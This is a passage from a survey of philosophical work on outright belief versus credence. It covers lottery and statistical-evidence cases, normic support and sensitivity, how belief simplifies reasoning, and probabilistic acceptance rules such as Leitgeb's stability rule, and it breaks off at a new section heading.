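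She compared the problem with a lottery. Alfred knows only that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets, so his credence that Bert will lose should be 0.95. Even if Bert does lose, Alfred did not know that he would. But if Alice believes that Bertha will lose because the seller tore up her stub before the draw, the reason for her belief is what makes Bertha lose, so it is more plausible that Alice knows. This comparison concerns knowledge, but Dana Nelkin argued in 2000 that someone in Alfred's position cannot rationally believe that a given ticket will lose either, which would block the lottery paradox at its first step.

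Enoch and colleagues proposed a different requirement, sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose you hold one of a million lottery tickets and believe it has lost because of the odds. Had it won, you would still believe this, so your belief is insensitive. Now suppose the lottery had only a thousand tickets, and you have read in the newspaper that the winning number isn't yours. If the paper would wrongly report a winning ticket as a loser about once in a thousand times, the chance that you have won is again about one in a million. But had you won, the paper would probably have printed your number, and you would not believe that you had lost. You seem to know that you have lost only in the newspaper case.

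The sensitivity test also distinguishes the witness's testimony from the market share in the bus cases. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still have 70% of the market. Sensitivity also fits the way courts treat DNA. A match at the scene of a crime seems much better evidence than a market share, even when there is no other reason to suspect the man, and his DNA would probably not have matched if he had been innocent.

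However, sensitivity is a poor requirement on rational belief. In *What Else Justification Could Be*, Smith imagines that Bob's lottery ticket wins, but the television announcer misreads the number and Bob believes he has lost. His belief is insensitive, since he holds it even though it is false, but it is as reasonable as it would be if the announced number had really won. Enoch and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal.

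Sensitivity also conflicts with closure, even for a single premise. If you read in the newspaper that your ticket lost, your belief that it lost may be sensitive. It follows from this belief that your ticket's winning and the paper's misprinting the number did not both happen. But if both had happened, you would still have believed that they had not, so your belief in this consequence is insensitive.

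Smith's own proposal, normic support, avoids both problems. A body of evidence normically supports a proposition if the proposition is true in all the most normal worlds where the evidence is true. Abnormal events, in this sense, must have an explanation, but they need not be rare. Tim normally gets home by six if some interference, such as roadworks, explains every late arrival, even if roadworks delay him most days.

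In Smith's example, a random number generator sets the background of his computer screen, which will be red for one number in a million and blue for all the others. He turns the computer on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about this, walks in and sees a blue screen. Smith's credence that the screen is blue should be 0.999999, higher than Bruce's, because Bruce's eyesight is not that reliable. But if the screen is red, something must have gone wrong with Bruce's eyesight or the lighting, whereas nothing need have gone wrong for the generator to produce the number for red. So only Bruce's evidence normically supports the proposition that the screen is blue, and Smith holds that only Bruce may believe it.

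In *Justification knowledge and normality*, Littlejohn (2020) states Smith's later view as the claim that a person has justification to believe a proposition if and only if her evidence normically supports it. Smith developed the account at length in *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016). On this account, nobody may believe of any ticket in a fair lottery that it will lose, because no ticket's winning would need more explanation than another's. Normic support is also closed under conjunction. If two propositions are each true in all the most normal worlds compatible with the evidence, so is their conjunction. Smith shows that the conjunction has as much normic support as its less well-supported conjunct.

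Closure also permits very improbable beliefs here. Smith wanted to allow a person to believe that someone apparently healthy won't soon have a fatal heart attack, because a sudden death would need explaining. If justification is closed under several premises, she may also believe that none of a million such people will. The probability of that is only about 0.00005 if each has one chance in 100,000 of dying this way in a given week. Smith did not find this clearly disastrous, but because of such results he remained neutral in the paper on whether justification is closed in this way.

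Normic support also seems to forbid some beliefs that most people would think safe. Every sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin is equally normal, so a person may not believe that the coin won't land heads every time. In a later paper, Smith defended the related claim that 92 heads in a row would not be surprising. DNA evidence is a harder case for him than for defenders of sensitivity, because an innocent man could match by coincidence, and this would need no further explanation.

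The rivals Ross lists also include safety, roughly the requirement that a belief could not easily have been false, and the requirement that evidence rule out the relevant possibilities of error. Michael Pardo argued that safety is the property that should matter in law, and Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defended sensitivity against him. Safety has trouble with the lottery unless one counts winning as something that could easily have happened, however long the odds.

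### Replies from those who tie belief to high credence

The simplest reply is that bare statistics can justify belief. Richard Foley argued in 1987 that the evidence that a lottery ticket will lose is at least as strong as the evidence that the room you have just left still has furniture in it, so if you are not justified in believing the first, you are not justified in believing the second. Smith answers that evidence can be strong either by making something probable or by normically supporting it. He argues that normic support matters even where it conflicts with probability, because someone who follows it can blame any error on bad luck or malfunction, whereas someone who relies on bare odds is responsible for the error. A defender of the threshold can reply that it is better to be wrong less often.

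Enoch and colleagues agree with this reply as applied to the law. They ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children, one that convicts only on knowledge of guilt or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the more accurate system. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, likewise argues that statistical evidence alone should be enough for a verdict.

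The result is harder to accept where blame is involved. A defender of the threshold must either say that you may believe Jake is a thief on the grounds that he is a man, or explain why you may believe it but not blame him.

Another reply is that you should not have a credence of 0.91 that Jake took the phone, perhaps because statistics about a group should not determine credences about what one of its members freely chose to do. Buchak objects that this breaks the link between credence and betting, since you should clearly bet on Jake if only money were at stake.

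A person could also blame others whenever doing so has higher expected moral utility than not blaming them, and treat blaming an innocent person as worse than letting a guilty one off. If the first mistake costs 9 units, the second costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing, blame is better whenever the credence in guilt is above 0.9. But then you should blame Jake at a credence of 0.91 based on the statistic alone. To prevent this, one could add a cost of, say, 90 units for blaming an innocent person on statistical evidence alone, which raises the threshold in such cases to 0.99. Buchak replies that a high enough credence would still justify blame, whereas we never think it right to blame someone on a bare statistic, even one of 99.9%. She concedes that giving up this absolute prohibition may not be very radical. Her more basic complaint is that the added cost reproduces the verdicts without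 explaining them.

On the certainty view, neither the witness nor the statistic makes belief rational as long as you take seriously the possibility that Jake is innocent. On a version like Clarke's, you might ignore the possibility that the witness is mistaken and so believe her. But a defender of this version would then have to explain why you may ignore that possibility and not the possibility that Barbara took the phone, although the two are about equally probable.

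The reluctance to rely on statistics may instead have a practical explanation. Enoch and colleagues imagine John outside a stadium where nearly everybody gets in without paying. If courts convicted people on such figures, John would face conviction whether or not he bought a ticket, so the law would give him almost no reason to buy one. Sensitivity and incentives both depend on whether the court would still have convicted John if he had bought a ticket. This is a good reason for courts to distrust statistics, but it can't explain why people deny that Alfred knows Bert will lose.

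### Resentment

In 2021 David Enoch and Levi Spectre took up the question of blame outside the courts. Enoch and Spectre, in *Statistical Resentment*, suppose that almost everyone in your workplace speaks ill of colleagues behind their backs. It would be absurd to resent a particular colleague for this on the strength of the statistic, though you could resent her if a reliable friend told you what she had said. They compared this with other responses to bare statistics:

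| Response | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Resenting a colleague because most colleagues are backbiters | Inappropriate |
| Convicting a spectator because most of the crowd did not pay | Inappropriate |
| Praising a philosopher's courage because most philosophers are brave | Inappropriate |
| Diagnosing a patient from how common a disease is | Appropriate |
| Buying a car because most cars from its region use little fuel | Appropriate |

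Moral encroachment is the view that a person needs more evidence for a belief when being mistaken would be morally worse. It has trouble explaining why praising someone on the basis of a bare statistic seems as odd as resenting them on that basis, since undeserved praise does little harm. It also doesn't explain why a very strong statistic fails to meet the higher standard when a fallible witness's testimony meets it.

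Some cases also count against explaining everything by a lack of belief. You might rationally believe, on specific and excellent evidence, that a friend is going to betray you, but it would still be strange to resent him before he had done anything. Enoch and Spectre settled on several partial explanations instead of a single one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether only beliefs can wrong people. Suppose a man who has struggled with alcohol comes home sober, with wine on his sleeve that somebody else spilled, and his wife concludes that he has been drinking. James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson argued in 2021 that it would be almost as objectionable for her to say that she was highly confident of it but did not quite believe it. Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, replies that this sounds bad only if her confidence goes beyond her evidence. On Quanbeck's view, believing that someone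 has done wrong can be a way of blaming them, and it settles the question for the believer, whereas a high credence does neither.

Buchak's argument therefore depends on how strong an attitude belief is. If Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre are right that ordinary belief is weak, a woman who says "I think my ticket will lose" is reporting a reasonable belief based only on the odds. In that case, bare statistics can justify belief, and blame requires something stronger than belief.

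## The work outright belief does in reasoning, 2008–2026

Buchak thought that people need outright belief to blame one another. Most dualists answer Jeffrey's challenge differently, by pointing out that people have limited memory and time. Nobody can consider everything that might go wrong, so people need a state in which they take some things as settled while they reason about the rest.

### Holton on intention and belief

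Richard Holton has defended a strong version of this idea since 2008, modelling belief on Michael Bratman's account of intention. Someone who can reach her family by phone all day may leave every arrangement open until the last minute, but then she has more to keep track of. If she decides in the morning who will pick up the children, she loses flexibility but has a simpler day. For Holton, a belief settles what is the case much as an intention settles what to do.

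Intentions and outright beliefs both have to be fairly stable to be useful. If you have chosen a restaurant after reading the reviews, one more review shouldn't make you start again, but a fire in the kitchen should. Likewise, Holton thought it can be reasonable to keep a belief despite minor new evidence, even if reconsidering would have changed your mind.

Holton concluded that people do not have credences, since nobody could store and revise so many numbers. He accepted that people believe things like "there is a 50% chance of heads", but took these to be outright beliefs about probabilities. His main evidence is how people handle probability problems. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9%. When experienced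 physicians saw a problem like this in percentages, fewer than one in ten got it right, and a third apparently ignored how rare the disease is. When the figures were given as counts (10 of 1,000 women have cancer, 9 of them test positive, and so do about 89 of the other 990), about half got it right.

Holton argued that if people reasoned with credences, percentages should be easier to use than counts, because the percentages are the credences the calculation needs. If people instead do arithmetic with the contents of their beliefs, counts should be easier.

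This is a good argument about explicit calculation, but it shows less about opinions people hold without calculating. A physician who can't apply Bayes' rule may still be surer of one diagnosis than of another and treat her patients accordingly. Holton allowed for states like this. Someone who hears rumours about a friend may stop trusting him with secrets, though she still half thinks him honest. On Holton's account, she treats both his honesty and his dishonesty as "live" possibilities, meaning ones she is ready to reason and plan with. She has an outright belief if only one is live, and a partial belief if both are. Holton held that a partial belief has no number and need not even rank one possibility above the other. But it is hard to see how she could decide how much to confide in her friend without some view of which is likelier. If partial beliefs vary in strength, they do much of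 what credences were meant to do. Many dualists therefore keep credences and share only Holton's account of why belief is useful.

### Belief as a default

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD to a shop on Canal Street. The express train costs $3 and gets him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has an even chance of skipping his stop, and if it does, he also pays a $5 late fee. The Broadway train therefore costs him $4.50 on average, and he takes the express.

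Renzo has taken a lot for granted, such as that the fares haven't changed and that nobody will rob him, though he is not certain of any of it. Suppose he also allows for a 0.0001 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy a second one. He now has four cases to consider instead of two:

| | Ticket accepted, Broadway train stops | Ticket accepted, it doesn't stop | Ticket rejected, it stops | Ticket rejected, it doesn't stop |
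| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credence | 0.49995 | 0.49995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Cost of Broadway train | $2 | $7 | $4 | $9 |
| Cost of express | $3 | $3 | $6 | $6 |

The average costs are now $4.5002 and $3.0003, so the extra work doesn't change his choice. Each further doubt of this kind would double the number of cases. With ten doubts there would be 2,048, too many for him to work through before the shop closes.

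Renzo also cannot first work out which doubts to ignore, because that would take more reasoning, in which he would again have to consider everything or ignore something without having thought about it. So he needs automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain propositions as true, which means weighing his options as he would if he supposed they were true. But he must be able to override these dispositions when a mistake would be disastrous. Ross and Schroeder therefore propose that believing something involves an overridable default disposition to treat it as true in reasoning.

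The disposition to treat a proposition as true is different from having a credence high enough to act on. When Renzo does the longer calculation, he acts as he would if he took the ticket for granted, but he doesn't take it for granted. Ross and Schroeder also imagine Quirin, who treats a proposition as true if his credence in it is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but as merely very probable if his credence is higher than that and below 1. On a threshold view, he still believes the proposition when his credence rises above 0.999999, although he has lost the disposition. Foley could reply that belief never required the disposition. The examples establish only that a high credence does not guarantee this useful disposition, and calling it belief needs further argument.

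### Four objections to thresholds that vary with the stakes

Ross and Schroeder mainly criticize theories like Weatherson's (2005) and Ganson's (2008), on which the credence needed for belief rises with the stakes. They argue that such theories conflict with four principles about belief.

The first principle is that someone who believes something false is wrong about it. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath had already used it against fixed thresholds. A person with a credence of 0.99 in a false proposition could protest that she took no stand and only thought it very probable. Ross and Schroeder point out that she could say the same if the threshold depended on her situation, so the objection applies to any threshold below 1. But the objection depends on accepting her protest, and Foley could reply that being 99% sure is taking a stand, and that most people would tell her she had been wrong.

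The second principle is that a fully rational person does not gain or lose a belief merely because of a change in her preferences or credences that has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Suppose Sarah wants one of three sandwiches in the fridge. She can see which one is tuna, and has a credence of 0.95 that the one on the right is almond butter and the other peanut butter, not the reverse. She prefers almond butter to tuna by one unit, and tuna to peanut butter by one unit, so the right-hand sandwich is a good choice. If she gradually comes to like almond butter hardly more than tuna, the tuna becomes the better choice once the difference falls below about 0.05 of a unit, because 0.95 × 0.05 is less than 0.05 × 1. On a stakes-sensitive theory, she then no longer believes that the right-hand sandwich is almond butter, though only her tastes have changed.

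Ross and Schroeder say that she keeps the belief and overrides the disposition. They add that this is the rational way to manage beliefs, since dropping a belief whenever the stakes rise and forming it again afterwards would waste effort. The objection is strong because it does not depend on unusual propositions or a particular way of stating the theory.

The other two principles concern evidence and consistency. The first is that a person should not believe something unless her evidence clearly favours it, but a simple stakes-sensitive theory allows her to. For example, most people have no decision that depends on whether Salvador Dalí's moustache, when he painted *The Persistence of Memory*, was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long. Taking this for granted would not alter their choices, so the theory counts them as believing it whatever their credence. Weatherson avoided this result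 by requiring a credence above one half. But suppose a man knows that American pennies land heads with a chance of 0.5005, and none of his decisions depend on the next toss. He would then count as believing that the penny will land heads.

A person also should not believe every member of a small set of related propositions that cannot all be true. Suppose Gala has a credence of 2/3 in each of three claims: that the number of hairs in the left half of Dalí's moustache is not divisible by three, that the number in the right half is not divisible by three, and that at least one of the two numbers is divisible by three. On Weatherson's theory, she believes all three if nothing she cares about depends on them.

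A defender could require a credence of at least, say, 0.9 for belief, with high stakes raising the threshold further. Gala and the man with the penny would then lack these beliefs, and it would take at least ten beliefs to produce an inconsistency. But this minimum would be as arbitrary as the fixed threshold that stakes were meant to replace, and the second objection would remain.

Ross and Schroeder trace the last three principles to one idea, that beliefs are rational only if they follow the rules that best balance saving effort against reaching good conclusions. For example, checking a new belief for consistency once takes less work than checking a person's beliefs every time she uses them. This idea makes the rationality of belief partly practical, which many epistemologists reject, though supporters of stakes-sensitive theories cannot consistently object to it on that ground.

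### Whether belief saves any work

In *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (2019), Staffel gives an example where outright belief clearly seems to save work. Someone wants to know how likely rain is during a tennis match, but can't remember where the match will take place. Her credences are 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and the chances of rain there are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. Her credence in rain should be 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772. If she takes it as settled that the match is in New York or Boston, she can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8, which is close enough.

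To do this, she has to raise her credences in New York and Boston from 0.48 to 0.5. The visitor in Clarke's theory did the same when she ignored the possibility that nobody in the office owned the Ford, and her credence in Alice rose from 0.6 to 0.67. Staffel calls this pseudo-conditionalization, because the person adjusts her credences as if she had learned that the ignored possibility was false. This keeps her credences in each context consistent with the probability axioms, but it requires the same calculation as ordinary conditionalization, which is very hard in general.

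Kinney notes in *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning* that people who see a cloudy sky become more confident of rain without any effort, whereas the exact updating rule applies to a probability distribution over everything they have opinions about. If someone has opinions about 20 yes-or-no questions, a full set of credences contains a number for each of the 1,048,576 (2^20) possible combinations of answers. With 30 questions, there are more than a billion combinations. When she learns that the answer to one question is yes, she has to set half of the numbers to 0 and rescale the others.

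She can store far fewer numbers if she knows which matters depend on which. If each depends directly only on the one before it, she needs 39, one for the first matter and two for each of the other 19. But then she has to calculate any credence she hasn't stored. This is easy when the matters form a chain, but if the dependencies are more tangled, the number of combinations to add up can again double with each new matter. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no method can solve every case quickly unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

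Staffel still thinks that beliefs exist to simplify reasoning, but she concludes that people do not manage them by pseudo-conditionalization, and she does not think it is an ideal they should aim for. A rule for managing beliefs can't be right if following it takes more effort than the beliefs save. This is awkward for anyone who says that beliefs exist to simplify reasoning and also requires them to be deductively cogent. It is less of a problem for Ross and Schroeder, because their consistency rule covers only small sets of related beliefs.

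What people do instead is an empirical question. They might ignore Los Angeles and leave their other credences at 0.48 each. These add up to 0.96, which violates the probability axioms, but the resulting credence in rain, 0.768, is closer here to the exact figure than 0.8 is. Staffel argues that such violations do little harm as long as people ignore only very improbable things.

She also considers the possibility that people don't store credences at all. Jonathan Weisberg has argued that confidence often arises when people remember something. When asked for the capital of Iceland, you will be surer of your answer the more easily "Reykjavik" comes to mind and the more related facts come with it. On Weisberg's view, people store information and recall it sometimes as an outright belief and sometimes as a credence. That fits the finding that people's probability estimates depend on how a possibility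 is divided up. They tend to give a higher total probability to buying a Volkswagen, buying a Porsche and so on than to buying a car. But his view also weakens dualism, because belief and credence would then be two ways of using the same information rather than separately stored opinions.

Kinney (2025), in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, responds to Staffel with a version of pseudo-conditionalization that avoids an intractable calculation. It depends on outright beliefs about which propositions influence which. In the example of the 20 matters, someone who believes outright that each depends directly only on the one before can work with 39 numbers instead of about a million. This role for belief is promising, because a reasoner unsure how everything was connected would have even more to calculate. But it is limited to beliefs about influence, so it does not explain why people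 believe outright that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey.

Dinges (2021), in *Beliefs don't simplify our reasoning, credences do*, worries instead that a high credence in something may already dispose people to treat it as true, without any further attitude. Dinges argues that the attitude that simplifies reasoning does not behave like belief. The tennis fan ignores the possibility that the match is in Los Angeles purely because of the odds, yet she wouldn't assert that it isn't there. And someone who ignores the chance of rain when planning a picnic may take it into account when travelling to her wedding in a delicate dress. Ross and Schroeder can explain the wedding case, because on their account a person can override a belief without losing it. The tennis case is harder to explain for dualists who think that bare statistics can't justify belief.

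Palmira (2023), in *Reasoning simplifying attitudes*, replies that people often do assert that their lottery ticket will lose, and that the doubt is about whether they should. Palmira also questions whether a disposition explains why reasoning becomes simpler. Suppose a logician believes that a formula is not a logical truth, but assumes that it is in order to derive a contradiction. She ignores the possibility that the formula is not a logical truth, even though she believes this and is disposed to treat it as true. Palmira concludes that a person simplifies her reasoning by representing something as true at that point in it. A credence of 0.9 leaves open that the proposition is false, so it can't simplify her reasoning unless she first rounds it up to 1.

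Dinges could accept most of this and say that a high credence is what makes people round up. The remaining disagreement would be about whether the rounded-up state is a belief or just a passing step in the reasoning. Palmira's own examples make the second answer tempting, because Palmira holds that people can also simplify their reasoning by accepting or imagining things they don't believe.

### Neglected alternatives

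In a 1995 paper, the psychologists Barbara Malt, Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy reported experiments on how people reason from a premise they regard as only probable. In one, some participants read a short story in which a character glimpses an animal and thinks it is probably a dog. Others were told outright that it was a dog. Both groups then judged how likely the animal was to chew slippers, and their answers did not differ significantly. The first group still remembered that the animal was only probably a dog, but they did not take that uncertainty into account in their judgments.

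Suppose you are 70% sure that an animal is a dog and 30% sure that it is a fox, and that half of dogs chew slippers but no foxes do. You should be 35% confident that it will chew slippers. If you ignore the possibility that it is a fox, you will be 50% confident.

Samuel Johnson, Thomas Merchant and Frank Keil published eight studies of this effect in 2020 and called it "belief digitization". Participants learned about two hypotheses that both fitted some information, one more plausible than the other. They acknowledged that the less plausible hypothesis might be true, but ignored it when making further predictions. This happened whether the favoured hypothesis was simpler, fitted the evidence better or just had a higher stated probability. Johnson and colleagues suggested that people find it hard to simulate several hypothetical worlds at once.

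In *No Credences in Active Reasoning*, forthcoming in *Noûs*, Ballarini uses findings like these to argue that credences play no part in deliberate reasoning. To reason with credences, a person would have to spread her confidence over the alternatives and carry all of them through to the conclusion. But people tend to attend to just one possibility at a time, even when they recognize others. Ballarini thinks they reason with beliefs about probabilities instead. Credences may still be involved in automatic processes, so the view is a dualism on which belief and credence belong to different kinds of thinking.

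Among views that reduce belief to credence, the certainty view fits the findings rather well. Clarke and Greco can say that participants who ignore the fox have credence 1 that the animal is a dog while they make the prediction. They would have to add that this credence can drop back to 0.7 a moment later, when someone asks how sure they are. Greco would not find that strange, because he thinks people believe things for some purposes and not for others.

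Someone who identifies belief with credence above a threshold can say that the participants have credences, since they report them, but fail to use them properly. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar failure when people judged a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts. That reply may be right, but it doesn't explain why people make the participants' particular mistake so regularly, whereas the view that they treat the more likely hypothesis as settled predicts it.

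The findings help dualists less than they seem to. People who say that the animal is probably a dog do not seem to believe outright that it is one, yet they treat it as one when they make predictions. If treating it as a dog is enough for believing that it is one, people are often wrong about what they believe. Ross and Schroeder avoid this result by claiming only that belief involves a disposition to treat something as true, not that the disposition is enough for belief. But then the experiments show that people ignore possibilities far more readily than they would if they ignored only very small risks, without showing that the participants believed anything outright about the animal.

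MacFarlane doubts that the purpose of belief is to explain what individuals do. Suppose Sam walks along a narrow board across a shallow ditch to get to his lunch. The usual explanation is that he believes the board will take him there. But Sam might refuse to cross a deep gorge on the same board, even if he still thought he would probably make it across. His credence and the length of the drop explain both choices, whereas his belief explains only the first. MacFarlane thinks belief matters because people need to coordinate. Foley had similarly said that juries and textbook writers need a yes-or-no attitude. On this approach, studies of people making predictions on their own would reveal little about why people have outright beliefs.

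### How far belief and credence can come apart

Dualists need not think that belief and credence vary independently. The most familiar gap between them is high credence without belief, as when someone is 99% sure that her lottery ticket will lose but does not believe that it will. Jackson suggests that belief depends on which possibilities a person's evidence makes salient, while credence depends on how probable the evidence makes them. Suppose one friend, who is right 90% of the time, tells you that the party is on Saturday, and another, who is right 95% of the time, says that it is on Saturday "but it could be Friday". You should be more confident that it is on Saturday after hearing the second friend, but on Jackson's view you may have a better claim to an outright belief after hearing the first. This view also covers cases where the evidence is testimony, which a rule against relying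 on bare statistics does not.

On Ross and Schroeder's account, the opposite gap, belief with a low credence, is possible, but it is harder to defend as rational. A man who has heard that the timetable has changed may keep planning his mornings around the 8:05 train out of habit, though he now doubts that it runs. But he will often miss work, and a rule that allowed such beliefs would lead to bad decisions. If the point of belief is to save effort while reaching roughly the conclusions that credences would support, then a rational belief normally needs a high credence, though a high credence need not come with a belief.

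This also answers Jackson's dilemma that belief is either superfluous or in conflict with credence. Like a rule of thumb, a belief can be useful even when it leads to the same choice as a person's credences would. When they would lead to different choices and the stakes are high, she should set the belief aside and use her credences, if she has time.

The remaining objection is that dualism posits two kinds of opinion where one would do. Schwarz compares belief with desire. Every desire has some strength, and nobody supposes that there are ungraded desires as well, even though the word "desire" is ungraded. Schwarz thinks the same may be true of belief, so we should not assume that ungraded belief exists just because the word "belief" is ungraded.

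Ross and Schroeder compare outright belief to intention. Philosophers once tried to explain action using only beliefs and desires, but most now accept, partly because of Bratman's work, that intention is a further state. People can want two incompatible things to different degrees and still have to settle on one. If wanting and intending are separate, being confident and believing outright could be separate too. In the thesis *Belief and Credence* (2019), Jackson similarly accepts a complicated picture of the mind as long as each state has a clear role.

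Neither comparison shows that outright belief exists, but Ross and Schroeder's explains what it would be for. They and Dinges accept that people leave improbable possibilities out of their reasoning, so any theory has to include whatever makes people do this. If people have lasting dispositions to take particular things for granted, dualism adds little to what everyone must accept. But if people use their credences and what is at stake to work out what to ignore each time, they do not need a separate state of belief to simplify their reasoning.

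## Rules that tie logically closed belief to probability, 2012–2025

People's outright beliefs should presumably fit their credences. From 2012, several philosophers looked for an acceptance rule, which takes a probability measure and returns the propositions to believe outright. They wanted the rule to meet three conditions. The beliefs it returns should be consistent and closed under logical consequence. None of them should be improbable. And a person should end up with the same beliefs whether she forms beliefs and then revises them on new evidence, or conditionalizes on that evidence and then forms beliefs.

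Believing only what has credence 1 meets all three demands, but leaves a person with very few beliefs. It is much harder to meet them while allowing belief in things that might be false. The visitor's credences about the Ford (0.6 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.1 for nobody in the office) show why.

### Thresholds and Preservation

With a threshold of 0.8, the visitor believes that Alice or Bob owns the Ford, because her credence in this is 0.9, and she believes nothing stronger. Her beliefs are logically closed. When she learns that the car is not Alice's, her credence in "Alice or Bob" falls to 0.75 and she stops believing it, although this contradicted nothing she believed.

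The 1985 logic of belief revision, which philosophers call AGM after its creators Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, forbids this. Two of its postulates matter most here:

- **Preservation.** If you do not believe that E is false, learning E should not make you give up any belief.
- **Inclusion.** After learning E, you should believe only what follows from E together with your old beliefs.

The threshold rule satisfies Inclusion and violates only Preservation. If the visitor believes H after learning E, her earlier credence in H given E reached the threshold. Her earlier credence in "if E, then H" was at least as high, so she already believed that conditional, and H follows from it and E.

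In 2018 Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson proved, as Genin reports, that if a person's beliefs are deductively cogent both before and after she learns something, a threshold above 0.5 and no higher than about 0.618 satisfies all six basic AGM postulates, including Preservation. The upper limit is the inverse of the golden ratio, and a short calculation shows why Preservation holds up to that point. Suppose someone with threshold t believes H, has no belief either way about E, and loses her belief in H on learning E. Her credence in E was below t, and so was her credence in H given E, so her credence that both are true was below t². If t² ≤ 1 − t, which is true for t up to about 0.618, her credence that they are *not* both true was above t, so she believed that as well. Together with H, it implies that E is false. If her beliefs were closed, she already believed that E was false, which contradicts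 the supposition that she had no belief either way about E.

The result covers only people whose beliefs happen to be logically closed. A threshold of 0.6 allows belief in things with a 40% chance of being false, so the result offers little to someone who thinks belief requires high confidence.

Preservation is open to doubt, as the Ford example shows. In the version that Genin takes from Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin, you have seen Alice driving a Ford, and you know that Bob's brother owns a Ford dealership. You conclude that Alice or Bob owns a Ford. Alice then tells you that hers was rented. You have lost your main reason for thinking that anybody in the office owns a Ford, so it seems sensible to give up your conclusion. Preservation instead requires you to keep the belief and conclude that Bob owns a Ford.

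The example is adapted from Keith Lehrer's 1965 variation on Edmund Gettier's cases of justified true belief that is not knowledge. If Bob does own the Ford, your original belief was true and justified, but you did not know it, because it depended on a falsehood about Alice. Lin and Kelly argue in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* (2012) that a theory of rational belief must violate Preservation to capture this dependence.

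Robert Stalnaker's 1994 example is less convincing. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, and concludes that both are Italian or both French, while still believing that Satie is French. Next she learns that Bizet and Satie are compatriots. Preservation requires her to conclude that all three are French, but Stalnaker thought that she could reasonably think that all three might be Italian. A defender of Preservation can point out that only one of her original beliefs has to be false if all three are French, while two have to be false if all three are Italian.

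Preservation also has some appeal, because a person who plans on the basis of her beliefs doesn't want to lose them whenever she learns something she had not ruled out. Leitgeb built his theory of belief around this idea.

### Leitgeb's stability rule

A proposition is stable at level t if a person's credence in it is above t and would stay above t if she learned anything compatible with it, leaving aside evidence to which she gave credence 0. Hannes Leitgeb proved that of any two stable propositions, one implies the other, so there is always a strongest one when there are finitely many possibilities. Under his 2013 stability rule, a person should believe this strongest proposition and whatever follows from it. Horacio Arló-Costa and Arthur Paul Pedersen had published a similar theory in 2012.

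To test a proposition, we need only consider the worst news compatible with it, which rules out every answer in the proposition except the least probable one and no answer outside it. For "Alice or Bob", the worst news is that the car is not Alice's, which leaves the proposition with a credence of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

| Proposition | Credence now | Credence after the worst compatible news |
| --- | --- | --- |
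| Alice owns it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bob owns it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nobody in the office owns it | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alice or Bob | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Alice or nobody | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Bob or nobody | 0.4 | 0.14 |

At t = 0.5 the strongest stable proposition is that Alice owns the car. At t = 0.7 it is that Alice or Bob owns it. At t = 0.8 the visitor believes only that one of the three answers is right, which she already knew. Preservation holds at every value of t. At t = 0.7, for example, if she learns that the car is not Alice's, she still believes that Alice or Bob owns it, and concludes that it is Bob's.

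Leitgeb later proposed a looser version, which he called the Humean thesis after Hume's description of belief as steady. It requires a person's strongest belief to be stable, but not to be the strongest stable proposition. He proved that, with t at 0.5, a person meets this requirement if and only if her beliefs are deductively cogent and she believes exactly those propositions in which her credence is at least as high as in her strongest belief. The Lockean thesis and closure can therefore both be true if the threshold may vary with a person's credences.

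The proof is simple when there are finitely many answers. If S is stable at 0.5, each answer in S is more probable than all the answers outside S put together. A proposition that does not follow from S leaves out at least one answer in S, so it is less probable than S even if it includes every answer outside S. A threshold equal to the credence in S therefore picks out exactly the propositions that follow from S. Conversely, suppose that some answer in S is no more probable than all the outside answers together. Replacing it with them gives a proposition that is at least as probable as S but does not follow from S, so the same threshold conflicts with closure. The visitor's permissible thresholds are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. A threshold of 0.7 is not permissible, because her beliefs are not closed at 0.7.

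Leitgeb also proves that a person's beliefs must be stable at t if her revisions satisfy all the AGM postulates and, whatever she learns, she believes only things in which her credence is then above t. This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts AGM, but someone who rejects Preservation because of the rented Ford will reject the premise that her revisions satisfy all the postulates.

Tommaso Flaminio and colleagues returned to fixed thresholds in 2025, in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*. Assuming that every possibility has nonzero probability, they proved that the beliefs at or above a threshold are closed exactly when each possibility in the least probable believed proposition is more probable than everything outside that proposition combined. This is the same condition as Leitgeb's stability at 0.5. It implies that if a person's strongest belief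 leaves n possibilities open, her credence in it must be above n/(n + 1). "Alice or Bob" leaves two possibilities open, so it needs a credence above 2/3, and it has 0.9. A strongest belief that left 100 possibilities open would need more than 0.99.

Flaminio and colleagues also show how to close a set of beliefs with the smallest possible change, using a method close to Jeffrey's rule. The visitor with a threshold of 0.7 could raise her credence in Alice from 0.6 to 0.7 and reduce the other two in proportion, to 0.225 and 0.075. She would then believe that the car is Alice's, and her beliefs would be closed. This makes sense if she has received a weak tip about Alice. Doing it only to close her beliefs would be odd, because she would become more confident without evidence.

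### How much the stability rule forbids

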